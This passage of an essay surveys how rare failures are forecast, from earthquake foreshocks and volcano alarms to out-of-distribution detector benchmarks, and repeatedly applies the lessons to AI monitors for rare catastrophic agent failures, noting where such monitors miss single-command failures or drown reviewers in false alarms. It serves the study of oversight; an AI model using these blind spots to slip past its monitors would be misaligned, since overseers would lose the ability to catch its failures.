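Earlier earthquakes are the most useful short-term precursors of larger ones. The seismologist Lucile Jones found in 1985 that about 6% of earthquakes in southern California are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres. This is far above the usual chance, but an alarm after every earthquake would still be false about 94% of the time. Such alarms would also miss many large earthquakes. At Parkfield, magnitude 5 foreshocks came before the earthquakes of 1934 and 1966, but not before those of 1901, 1922 and 2004.

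Foreshocks may not differ from other earthquakes at all. The largest aftershock is typically about 1.2 magnitudes smaller than the main earthquake, and earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. If an earthquake produces roughly one aftershock within 1.2 magnitudes of its own size, it should produce about

10^(−1.2) ≈ 0.06

aftershocks larger than itself. That is close to the 6% Jones observed. On this view, seismologists call an earthquake a foreshock only because one of its aftershocks happened to be larger, and nothing about the first shock could reveal this beforehand.

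Clustering models forecast earthquakes by adding a constant background rate to a contribution from every past earthquake, which is greater for larger earthquakes and fades with time. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) has tested such models in several countries since 2007, using forecasts that computers generate before the earthquakes occur. The clustering models generally do better than models with constant rates, mostly because they predict aftershocks. But the probability they give for a large earthquake on the following day rarely exceeds a few percent, and it does not rise before a large earthquake that has no foreshocks.

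Molchan and Keilis-Borok think that this approach may make large earthquakes look less predictable than they are. Large earthquakes are rare, so a model that fits the whole record well is mainly a good model of aftershocks. If some large earthquakes follow an unusually quiet period, as seismologists have reported, a clustering model would lower its estimate just before them. Molchan and Keilis-Borok reasonably object to treating the models' limits as the limits of prediction. But anyone who proposes another precursor still has to show that it works in advance, and the best evidence Molchan and Keilis-Borok offer is M8's mixed record.

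The objection also applies to AI monitors. A model trained to predict everything an agent does will learn mostly about ordinary steps, so a low average error would be weak evidence that it can recognise the rare steps that lead up to a catastrophe.

### A possible signal two hours before large earthquakes

A precursor too faint to see before one earthquake might still show up when records from many earthquakes are added together. In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet (2024) defend a signal of this kind that they reported in 2023. They collected 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, with a position every five minutes. For each station, they calculated how the ground would have moved if the fault had begun to slip slowly at the point where the earthquake later started. They then multiplied the actual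 movement by the expected movement, gave noisy stations less weight, and added up the results. The total grows if the ground moves as expected and stays near zero if it moves at random.

The signal grew over about the last two hours. By the end, its running average was 1.82 times the highest value of the previous 46 hours. Only 0.3% of 100,000 trials using records from random times produced a ratio that large.

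GPS stations in the same region share errors, such as those from the atmosphere, so they can appear to move together when the ground is still. Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reported that the signal disappeared when the geologist Kyle Bradley and his co-author Judith Hubbard subtracted the movement that stations had in common. Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to do the subtraction. They also found that the shared movement alone produced a similar rise.

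Their main defence is that the subtraction may remove a real signal along with the noise. They tested this by adding an artificial signal to noise recorded a day earlier, and the subtraction did erase it. But when they used noise from other periods, the subtraction usually made the artificial signal easier to see, which weakens the defence considerably.

To test for shared noise more directly, they shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake, which keeps the noise but scrambles the geography of the slip. The ratio was at least as high as the real one in 6.5% of the shuffles, which is much weaker evidence than 0.3%. The typical shuffled ratio was still 1.23, so shared noise probably accounts for a significant part of the rise. The signal was strongest when they assumed the correct locations and persisted only under small changes to the direction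 of slip, both of which count in its favour. Adding more recent earthquakes, for a total of 109, raised the ratio to 2.1. They also withdrew their earlier claim of a regular oscillation before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan.

The origin of the signal is still uncertain, but even if it is a real precursor, it cannot yet provide a warning. The calculation uses the place, time and slip direction of an earthquake that has already happened, and Bletery and Nocquet acknowledge that they cannot detect the signal before an individual earthquake. The signal found by averaging the periods before many abrupt warmings in the last ice age had the same limitation.

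### Why volcanoes often give more warning

Magma has to rise before most eruptions. As it does, it cracks the surrounding rock, causing small earthquakes, and makes the ground swell. It also releases gas as the pressure on it falls. An earthquake doesn't require magma to rise and can begin on a very small patch of fault. AI failures may differ in a similar way, with some needing preparation that a monitor can watch for, such as collecting passwords, and others taking only a single command.

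Grasso and Zaliapin, in *Predictability of Volcano Eruption*, studied 15 eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion, between 1988 and 2001. Before lava reached the surface, the volcano produced swarms averaging 120 small earthquakes an hour. The swarms lasted four hours on average, ranging from half an hour to 36 hours. An alarm at 60 earthquakes a day would have caught all 15 eruptions. Its false alarms would have been swarms in which magma moved but stopped underground. These are more informative than ordinary false alarms because the dangerous process had begun.

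Earlier warning was much harder. Grasso and Zaliapin raised a five-day alarm whenever the number of earthquakes in the previous five days passed a threshold. When alarms covered 20% of the time, this rule predicted 65% of the eruptions more than a day ahead, but over 90% of the alarms were false. They also chose the best settings using the same 15 eruptions, so the rule would probably do worse in a prospective test.

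Even at one volcano, a precursor may work for only one kind of eruption. Grasso and Zaliapin cite work on Etna, in Sicily, where clusters of regional earthquakes occurred within the 40 days before 9 of 11 flank eruptions. The same method showed no significant pattern around 10 summit eruptions. A monitor based on the flank eruptions would have seemed reliable but failed to predict eruptions at the summit.

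### Extrapolating to the moment of failure

In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a way to forecast the date of an eruption, now known as the failure forecast method. It assumes that rock close to breaking deforms faster and faster. If R is the rate of some sign, such as earthquakes per day or millimetres of swelling per day, then

dR/dt = A R^α

where A and α are constants. Values of α near 2 are common, and in that case the equation has a simple solution:

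1/R = A (t_f − t)

The inverse of the rate falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the failure time t_f. Suppose a volcano's earthquake rate is 10 per day on day 0, 12.5 on day 2, 16.7 on day 4 and 25 on day 6. The inverse rates are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, so the line reaches zero on day 10.

The method needs no record of earlier eruptions at the same volcano, which makes it attractive for forecasting failures that have not happened before, but it is sensitive to noise. A last count of 20 or 30 instead of 25, which is within ordinary chance variation, would have moved the forecast to day 11.5 or day 9.2. Bell and colleagues showed in 2011 that the usual straight-line fit is also biased, because errors in an inverse rate do not follow the normal distribution that the fit assumes. They recommended fitting the rates themselves with a more suitable statistical model.

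More serious errors arise when the volcano does not follow the equation. The acceleration may stop because the magma stalls, which a forecaster cannot predict from the first part of the curve. At Piton de la Fournaise, a smooth acceleration over the last 10 to 15 days appeared only in the average of all 15 eruptions. Before a typical eruption, the rate jumped from fewer than 20 earthquakes a day to more than 2,000, so there was no gradual curve to extend.

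### Forecasts at Whakaari and at unfamiliar volcanoes

Steam-driven eruptions are especially hard to forecast, because heated groundwater can explode with little new magma near the surface. One killed 22 people on Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, in December 2019. Dempsey and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise patterns in the island's continuous seismic vibrations before eruptions. When they left out each eruption in turn from the training data, the model would have given at least four hours' warning of four of the five, including the one in 2019. The most useful sign was a burst of seismic energy lasting about four hours, which came hours to days before most eruptions.

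In a 2022 evaluation, Dempsey and colleagues found that an improved version could have forecast six of seven eruptions with about 14 days under alarm per year. During an alarm, the chance of an eruption within 48 hours was about 8%, or 126 times the chance at other times, so most alarm periods would have passed without an eruption. The improved version is still far more efficient than the other methods.

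| Method and target | Events caught | Share under alarm | Efficiency (1 − n − τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M8, earthquakes of about magnitude 8 | 9 of 11 | 33% | 0.49 |
| M8, earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 | 30 of 52 | 34% | 0.24 |
| Earthquake counts, Piton de la Fournaise | 65% of 15 | 20% | 0.45 |
| Seismic patterns, Whakaari | 6 of 7 | 4% | 0.82 |

The Whakaari figure is based on only seven eruptions, so one more missed eruption would lower the efficiency to about 0.68. The researchers also developed the system after all seven had happened. Leaving an eruption out of the training data keeps the model from memorising it, but researchers who know the whole record can still choose a design that fits it.

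Forecasting eruptions at a volcano with no recorded eruptions requires precursors learned from other volcanoes. Ardid and colleagues (2022) compared 18 eruptions in New Zealand, Alaska and Kamchatka and found that in the days before many of them, medium-frequency vibrations grew stronger relative to high-frequency ones. They suggested that minerals or other material had sealed the rock above the groundwater, so that pressure built up underneath. This explanation gives a reason to expect the same pattern at other volcanoes with similar plumbing, but not at those without it.

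In 2025, Ardid and colleagues tested transfer more directly with 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes. They trained a model on some of the volcanoes and applied it to one that was not in its training data. The model was about as accurate as one trained on the target volcano, and more accurate than a simple alarm based on the strength of the vibrations. Matching the local model was easier than it sounds, because the volcanoes averaged fewer than two recorded eruptions each, which left a local model little to learn from. But a monitor for rare failures also has little local data, and in this study examples from other volcanoes made up for the shortage.

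This is stronger evidence for shared precursors than the simulated tipping points, because the data came from real volcanoes and included their ordinary noise. It supports the hope that a monitor trained on many AI agents could warn about a new agent that fails in a known way. But the failure at all 24 volcanoes was an eruption, and the test included no flank collapses, in which the side of a volcano slides away, sometimes without an eruption.

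## Public warnings and the cost of false alarms

During an alarm from the best forecasting system at Whakaari, the chance of an eruption within two days is only about 8%. Officials who receive such a forecast have to decide whether it justifies evacuating a town or closing a mountain. Acting on a false alarm and failing to act before an eruption have both caused heavy losses.

### Two alarms without an eruption

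La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally had about 15 recorded earthquakes a month. In March 1976 it had 607, and on 8 July a series of steam explosions began. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) lists the conflicting advice that officials received. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff thought the most feared kind of eruption extremely unlikely, while Robert Brousse expected a 30-megaton explosion. John Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall.

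Scientists then reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, a sign of new magma near the surface. On 15 August the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, ordered about 73,600 people to leave. The next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000. The volcano exploded 26 times in all, but nobody died and no new magma came out; the glass had come from an eruption in 1530.

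The evacuation lasted up to six months and cost about $342 million in 1976 dollars, or roughly $4,700 per person. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that some islanders still consider the evacuation unnecessary and that the crisis left a lasting distrust of science.

The decision was more reasonable than its outcome suggests. In 2007 seven volcanologists estimated how strongly each sign pointed to an eruption, and Hincks and colleagues combined their answers in a probability model. For 31 August 1976 it gave about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of no eruption. The experts knew how the crisis had ended, which may have influenced their answers. The study's summary, *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis*, also calls the diagnostic power of the signs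 "generally weak". But the estimate supports neither the prefect's near-certainty nor Tazieff's reassurance.

The alarm at Mammoth Lakes, a Californian ski resort, was much milder. The town lies at the edge of Long Valley, a huge volcanic crater. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in May 1980, and the valley floor began to rise. In May 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a notice, the lowest of its three warning levels. The National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations* quotes the notice as stating that the probability and timing of an eruption could not yet be determined. The USGS believed that magma had moved towards the surface, but could not tell whether it would erupt or solidify underground.

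Residents of Mammoth Lakes first learned of the 1982 volcano notice from a newspaper, and no eruption followed. A Los Angeles Times opinion article, *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022), reports that tourism plummeted, property sales fell by as much as half and about 40% of residents left within two years. Economists found less damage. *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* (1990) concluded that the notices reduced investment and perceived home values but had no effect on recreational visits. *The Economic Effects of Volcanic Alerts* (Peers, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) estimated that alerts lowered house prices in 1982–83 and again in 1991–97, but found them to be poor predictors of long-term economic trends. Local accounts probably blamed the notice for some losses that had other causes, such as the earthquakes themselves.

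### Warnings that came in time

The most famous successful earthquake warning came before a magnitude 7 earthquake at Haicheng, in north-east China, on 4 February 1975. The US Geological Survey's *Historic Earthquakes* describes months of changes in land elevation and groundwater, along with reports of strange animal behaviour. A burst of foreshocks then led officials to order an evacuation. Accounts of when they gave the order range from the previous day to about five and a half hours before the earthquake. About 2,000 people died, some of them from cold or fire afterwards. A city of about a million might have lost far more.

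Later research made the prediction look less impressive. In 2006 an international group examined the surviving records and interviewed witnesses. According to *This Day in History*, published by That's, the group found that individual scientists had made short-term predictions but there was no official one, and that foreshocks alone triggered the final decisions. In 1976 an earthquake that officials had not predicted killed some 240,000 people at Tangshan.

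The warning at Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was based on much better evidence. The volcano had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began in April 1991. Philippine and American scientists installed instruments and created a five-level alert scale. In late May they measured a tenfold increase in sulphur dioxide, a gas that magma releases as it rises, and in early June lava appeared at the surface. As the signs grew stronger, officials widened the evacuation zone in steps from 10 to 40 kilometres.

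The volcano erupted on 15 June, in one of the largest eruptions of the century. Several hundred people died, many of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash. The USGS later estimated that the forecasts had saved at least 5,000 lives and $250 million in property, and the property alone was worth several times the cost of monitoring and evacuation. Because the warning signs grew gradually, officials could postpone the most expensive measures until an eruption was likely. At Guadeloupe the signs also grew stronger for months, but they never showed clearly whether magma was coming.

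### Dangers that officials missed or played down

Mount Ontake, in central Japan, gave weaker signs. On 10 and 11 September 2014 the Japan Meteorological Agency counted 52 and 85 small earthquakes there. It informed local authorities but kept the alert at level 1, then labelled "normal". On 27 September a steam-driven eruption caught hikers near the summit and left 63 people dead or missing. A continuous tremor had begun only 11 minutes earlier. In 2022 a court criticised the agency for leaving the alert unchanged without examining the data more carefully, but was not convinced that a proper examination would have led it to raise the level in time.

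Three weeks before the deadly eruption of Whakaari in December 2019, officials raised the volcano's alert to level 2, the highest level for a volcano that is not erupting. Tours continued, and 47 people were on the island when it erupted. The alert described the state of the volcano, but nobody had tied it to a rule about when visitors should stay away.

Before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy, residents were reassured when they needed a warning. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had alarmed people with predictions based on radon gas. Shortly before a government commission of experts met there on 31 March, a senior civil protection official told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. Small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one, and they slightly raise the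 chance that one will follow. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some had stayed indoors after a strong shock earlier that night, although local custom was to go outside, and relatives blamed the reassurance.

In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut the official's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions. The prosecution alarmed many forecasters, including John Ewert, a former head of the Cascades Volcano Observatory, according to the Los Angeles Times. Although nobody could have predicted the earthquake, officials could have told residents that the risk had risen but was still low.

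### How often alert levels rise before eruptions

Famous cases are a poor guide to how well warnings usually work. Between 1990 and 2013, 194 eruptions occurred at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries where observatories already used alert levels and kept continuous records of those levels.

| What the observatory did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised the alert | 75 | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
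| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a high level beforehand | 10 | 5% |

Even if an alert at any raised level counts as a success, observatories anticipated only about one eruption in five. Many of the eruptions they missed were small explosions with few detectable signs, and they anticipated about 30% of larger eruptions. Better instruments also helped, raising the share from 14% at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers to 43% at those with three or four, along with other instruments.

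False alarms were less common than the number of missed eruptions might suggest. About a third of all alerts ended without an eruption, which implies roughly 59 false alarms. Excluding alerts that came too late or ended too early, 38 were followed by an eruption and 59 were not, so about 39% were correct. Observatories that miss four eruptions in five could probably raise the alert more readily, at least where a higher level only prompts people to prepare.

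*Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) compiled reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011. Of the 134 volcanoes where the length of the unrest was known, 61 erupted, or 46%. Of the 198 where the time since the previous eruption was known, 135 erupted, or 68%. The share that erupted therefore depends heavily on which records are complete. The true share is probably lower, because observers are less likely to report unrest that doesn't lead to an eruption.

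Lead time also varied by type of volcano. The median time from the first reported unrest to the eruption was 35 days at stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones, and 137 days at the broader shield volcanoes. At volcanoes with several vents or a more complicated structure, it was two days, though that figure comes from only three eruptions. Phillipson and colleagues found no reliable link between how long a volcano had been quiet and how long its unrest lasted, so a volcano that has been quiet for a long time may still erupt after only a short warning.

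### When a small probability is worth acting on

A simple rule can tell officials how likely a disaster must be before they act. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the disaster happens, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the probability of disaster is p, doing nothing leads to an average avoidable loss of p × L. The precaution is worthwhile if this exceeds its cost:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

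This is the cost-loss rule. The earthquake alarm policy that compares the daily chance of an earthquake with the ratio of the two losses is a version of it. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* similarly combines eruption probabilities with a cost-benefit analysis to decide when to evacuate the area around Vesuvius.

The Guadeloupe evacuation cost $342 million. Suppose that a major eruption would have killed one in ten of 73,000 people who stayed, and that officials valued each life at $1 million in 1976 money. Evacuating would then have avoided a loss of $7.3 billion, so the threshold probability for evacuating is 342 / 7,300, or 4.7%. Tomblin's 12.5% and the later estimate of 40% are both well above that, so the evacuation was justified. But if the eruption would have killed only one person in a hundred, the threshold rises to 47%, which is higher than both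 estimates. The experts argued mainly about whether magma was rising, but the decision depended just as much on how deadly an eruption would be. The 40% estimate also covers magmatic eruptions of every size, so the chance of a very deadly one was lower.

An official who follows the rule will often raise false alarms. If the threshold is 4.7%, no disaster will follow about 95 in 100 evacuations ordered at that probability, but each evacuation will still have been the right decision. Cheaper precautions have lower thresholds. If closing the summit of Ontake for a week would have cost $200,000 and saved 60 lives worth $5 million each in an eruption, the closure would have been worthwhile at any probability of eruption above one in 1,500.

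The rule requires a numerical estimate of the loss, L. If a catastrophe could destroy everything of value, L has no clear limit and the threshold falls towards zero, so any precaution would be justified against any possibility, however remote. The rule also cannot be used to choose between precautions, because all of them seem infinitely valuable and some might themselves carry a tiny risk of catastrophe. One response is to fix a budget and spend it on whatever reduces the probability most, but the size of the budget is then a matter of judgement that the rule does not settle.

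An unknown probability is less of a problem if everyone's estimates fall on the same side of the threshold for acting. With a threshold of 4.7%, Tomblin's estimate and the later one both supported evacuation, so officials did not need to know which was better. With a threshold of 20%, the two estimates would have led to opposite decisions. The USGS gave no probability at Mammoth Lakes, and there is none for an AI agent's unseen failures. Even without an estimate, an operator can calculate the threshold from the costs. If stopping an agent costs $100 and would prevent a loss of $10 million, the operator only has to judge whether the chance of failure is above one in 100,000.

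The rule also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears them. Peers and colleagues point out that the US government offers disaster relief for direct damage but little or nothing to businesses and homeowners who lose money because of an alert. These people have good reason to oppose warnings that benefit the public as a whole. Compensating them would not change the total cost, but it might make officials more willing to issue warnings.

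Similar reasoning applies to deciding whether to develop a warning system. Schulze, Brookshire and colleagues (1990), in *Should We Try to Predict the Next Great U.S. Earthquake?*, wrote that the value of earthquake prediction depends on the chance of success and the odds of false predictions. They also believed short-term prediction had become technically possible, but the experience at Parkfield does not support this.

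### Announcing a probability instead of a prediction

For decades Japan planned for a great earthquake on the assumption that scientists might predict it days ahead, but the government gave that up in 2017. Now, when a strong earthquake strikes near the Nankai Trough, a long fault off the Pacific coast, the Meteorological Agency can announce that a much larger one has become more likely than usual.

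The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory of a raised risk of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off the island of Kyushu. Worldwide, 6 of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more had been followed within a week by one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area, or about one in 240. The official estimate for the Nankai Trough was then a 70–80% chance of a great earthquake within 30 years, or roughly one in 1,000 for an average week. The risk had therefore risen about fourfold, but the chance that no great earthquake would follow within the week was still above 99%.

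The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes and otherwise carry on as normal for a week, but it did not order a general evacuation. This fits the cost-loss rule, since a one-in-240 chance can justify buying water but not evacuating a coastline. Many people went further. Shoppers emptied shelves of bottled water, holidaymakers cancelled trips, and the resort of Shirahama closed its beaches in the busiest week of the year. The prime minister cancelled a visit to Central Asia. No great earthquake came, and the advisory ended on 15 August.

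Fixed criteria limit how often this happens. In January 2025 another earthquake off Kyushu prompted an official review, but it was below the required magnitude of 7, so the agency issued no advisory. A separate system covers the coast further north, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake came two days before the Tohoku disaster of 2011. The agency first used this system in December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, and put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week at about one in 100. No earthquake of that size occurred that week either.

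Two quiet weeks are to be expected at these probabilities, so they are not evidence for or against the advisories. It would take hundreds of advisories to check whether one in 240 is the right figure, and until then the public has to take it on trust.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Axelsson expected security officers to stop responding if most of their alarms were false. Disaster officials worry about the same effect, often called the cry-wolf effect, and there is some evidence for it. Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* (2016) reports that some residents of Haicheng refused to leave because they had lived through a string of false alarms.

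Laboratory experiments also find an effect, but not at every level of false alarms. In a study the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published in 1984, volunteers who expected an electric shock showed less fear the second time if the experimenters had cancelled the first threat. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied decisions rather than fear, by having volunteers choose each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Volunteers made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved their compliance and decisions.

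Field studies disagree about how much false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. Dow and Cutter (1998) questioned residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 that had prompted evacuation orders but struck elsewhere. The false alarms had little influence on whether people intended to leave the next time. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found a larger effect in records of American tornadoes. They used the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Unlike the false-alarm rate, it leaves out quiet days without a warning. Where this ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with a higher ratio were less likely to take shelter, even though residents had a poor idea of the ratio.

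Places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that also affect deaths, so mistrust may not fully explain the tornado figures. Still, the evidence suggests a real effect that is usually modest. The effect may depend on how people interpret the alarm. When a hurricane turns away at the last moment, residents can see why officials were worried. Someone who reviews an AI monitor's alerts may see hundreds of false ones a week with no such near misses. That situation is closer to the very high false alarm rates that harmed decisions in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment.

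A false alarm can leave people better prepared. Volcanic unrest at Rabaul, in Papua New Guinea, between 1983 and 1985 cost more than $22 million, according to Phillipson and colleagues, and no eruption followed for ten years. But the town had made plans and held drills. When strong earthquakes began one night in September 1994, most residents left before the volcano erupted the next morning, many without waiting for an order.

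False alarms can also discourage the people who issue warnings. In January 1983 a large swarm of earthquakes at Mammoth Lakes brought scientists close to raising the alert to its second level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*. Local politicians and businesses were lobbying against the existing notice. In 1984 the USGS abolished its three-level system and declared that an eruption posed no immediate threat, without consulting the scientists who were studying the valley. Its director denied that the complaints had influenced him, and the earthquakes had become less frequent. The town also gained a second road out in case an eruption blocked the first, but a local politician made sure that no sign mentioned its purpose, and the road was marked "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop".

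## Benchmark tests of detectors for unfamiliar inputs and robot failures

A fair test of an earthquake or eruption forecast can take years. Machine-learning researchers can test a detector much faster because they choose which inputs count as unfamiliar. But that choice also makes it easy for knowledge of the supposedly unseen inputs to influence the detector's design.

### How an out-of-distribution benchmark works

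A researcher trains an image classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The researcher then runs the detector on a mix of new CIFAR-10 photographs and images from another dataset, and measures how well its scores separate the two sources. Images from the other dataset are called near out-of-distribution (OOD) if they resemble the training data, such as photographs of other animals, and far OOD if they don't, such as house numbers and close-ups of textures.

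Most papers report the AUROC and the confusingly named "false positive rate at 95%". This second measure is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. For a danger monitor, that is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Random guessing would give a miss rate of 95%.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence:

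confidence(x) = largest p(c | x) among the known classes c

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c for image x. The detector treats low confidence as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. But the probabilities always add up to 1 across the known classes, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs cannot give any probability to "neither" when shown an aeroplane. If its internal scores for the aeroplane are 6 for cat and 1 for dog, its confidence in "cat" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹), or about 99%.

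Another family of scores uses distance. Before choosing a class, a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance compares these with the average features of each class:

distance(x) = smallest value of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) among the known classes c

Here, f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With only one feature, the result is the square of the number of standard deviations between the image and the nearest class average.

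A density score comes from a model that estimates how probable the whole image is:

score(x) = log p(x)

The detector flags images with a low score.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The researcher adds sample outliers and trains the classifier to be unsure about them, by minimising

−log p(y | x) − λ × (average of log p(c | o) over all classes c)

The first term is small when the classifier gives a familiar image x its correct label y. The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes for an outlier o, and λ sets the weight of this term. At test time, the detector again flags inputs on which the classifier has low confidence.

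### The house-number problem

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported a failure of density, which seems to be the most principled of these scores. They trained several kinds of density model on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models rated the house numbers as more probable than their own training data, which surprised many researchers. Models trained on house numbers, however, rated CIFAR-10 photographs as less probable.

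Part of their explanation was that pixel values in the two datasets have similar averages but vary less in the house-number images. To see why this matters in a simplified case, suppose familiar pixel values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and unfamiliar ones have the same average but a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, the log density of an unfamiliar value is higher on average by 4/8 − 1/8 = 0.375. A small colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values. If they are independent, these differences add up to 1,152, so a typical unfamiliar image has a density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical familiar one.

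In this example, a detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low densities, and Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed such a test. The test fails when inputs from an unfamiliar source have densities in the normal range.

Later researchers found other causes. Serrà and colleagues showed that density models favour simple images, which a compression program can store in few bytes, and they corrected the score for this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that normalizing flows, a common type of density model, mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. These relations are similar in all kinds of photographs, so they reveal little about what a picture shows. Neither finding removes the problem Le Lan and Dinh identified, which is that even a perfect density depends on the units of measurement.

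*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple case to show that a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data, centred on 0, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives about 0.92, because it ranks larger values as less familiar. But if the unfamiliar values were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. Choosing the better detector therefore requires knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

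### Rankings that change with the dataset

No detector does best on every test. *RankOOD* (2025) presents a detector based on the order in which a classifier ranks its classes, and compares 34 methods using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and the more varied TinyImageNet as the familiar data. On average, the new method came second on unfamiliar images close to the familiar ones ("near" images) and third on those further away ("far" images). It ranked first on near images with TinyImageNet, but led by only half a percentage point in AUROC. It did better than earlier methods based on class rankings on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and about the same on CIFAR-10. Another method, G-ODIN, did worst on near images for all three datasets.

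Averages also hide how many unfamiliar images the detectors miss. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, detectors based on confidence and similar scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. The simple confidence score, which dates from 2016, is still competitive with much more elaborate methods. Combining confidence with distance helped some classifiers recognise textures as unfamiliar, but gave no clear advantage on other unfamiliar images.

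### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that small improvements will not fix these detectors, because the detectors do not measure whether an image comes from a different source. Distance scores measure whether the image has unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

In one experiment, a classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.54, because the classifier had never needed features that distinguish dogs from cats. Confidence can produce the opposite error, making familiar images look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier should have low confidence in any single label. When only these photographs were compared with unfamiliar ones, confidence gave an AUROC of around 0.6.

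The researchers also measured how much of the error any feature-based method could remove. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even this classifier could not separate the two completely, and the error it left shrank only slowly with larger models. Much of the other error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to pick the most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

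Another popular method measures uncertainty about a model's parameters, for example by training several copies and checking whether they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data grow, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist. In a small experiment, detection got worse as researchers added familiar data.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

(share unfamiliar / share familiar) × p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

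Familiar data can provide only p(x | familiar), the distribution of familiar inputs. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires some assumption about their source.

The criticism is a convincing argument against expecting guarantees, but it does not make these scores useless. Li and colleagues accept that some methods do reasonably well on benchmarks, and that training on many classes beforehand generally helps. A user may also care more about mistakes than about where an input came from. In one of their examples, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on familiar data, but its uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. SNLI poses the same kind of question, so the model may well answer many of its examples correctly, and flagging those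 would be a false alarm for anyone concerned with errors.

For an unseen catastrophe, p(x | unfamiliar), the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, is unknown, so a monitor has to use a substitute signal such as unusual features or model uncertainty. The monitor's usefulness then depends on how well that signal predicts harm, which an image benchmark does not measure.

### How outliers leak knowledge of the unseen

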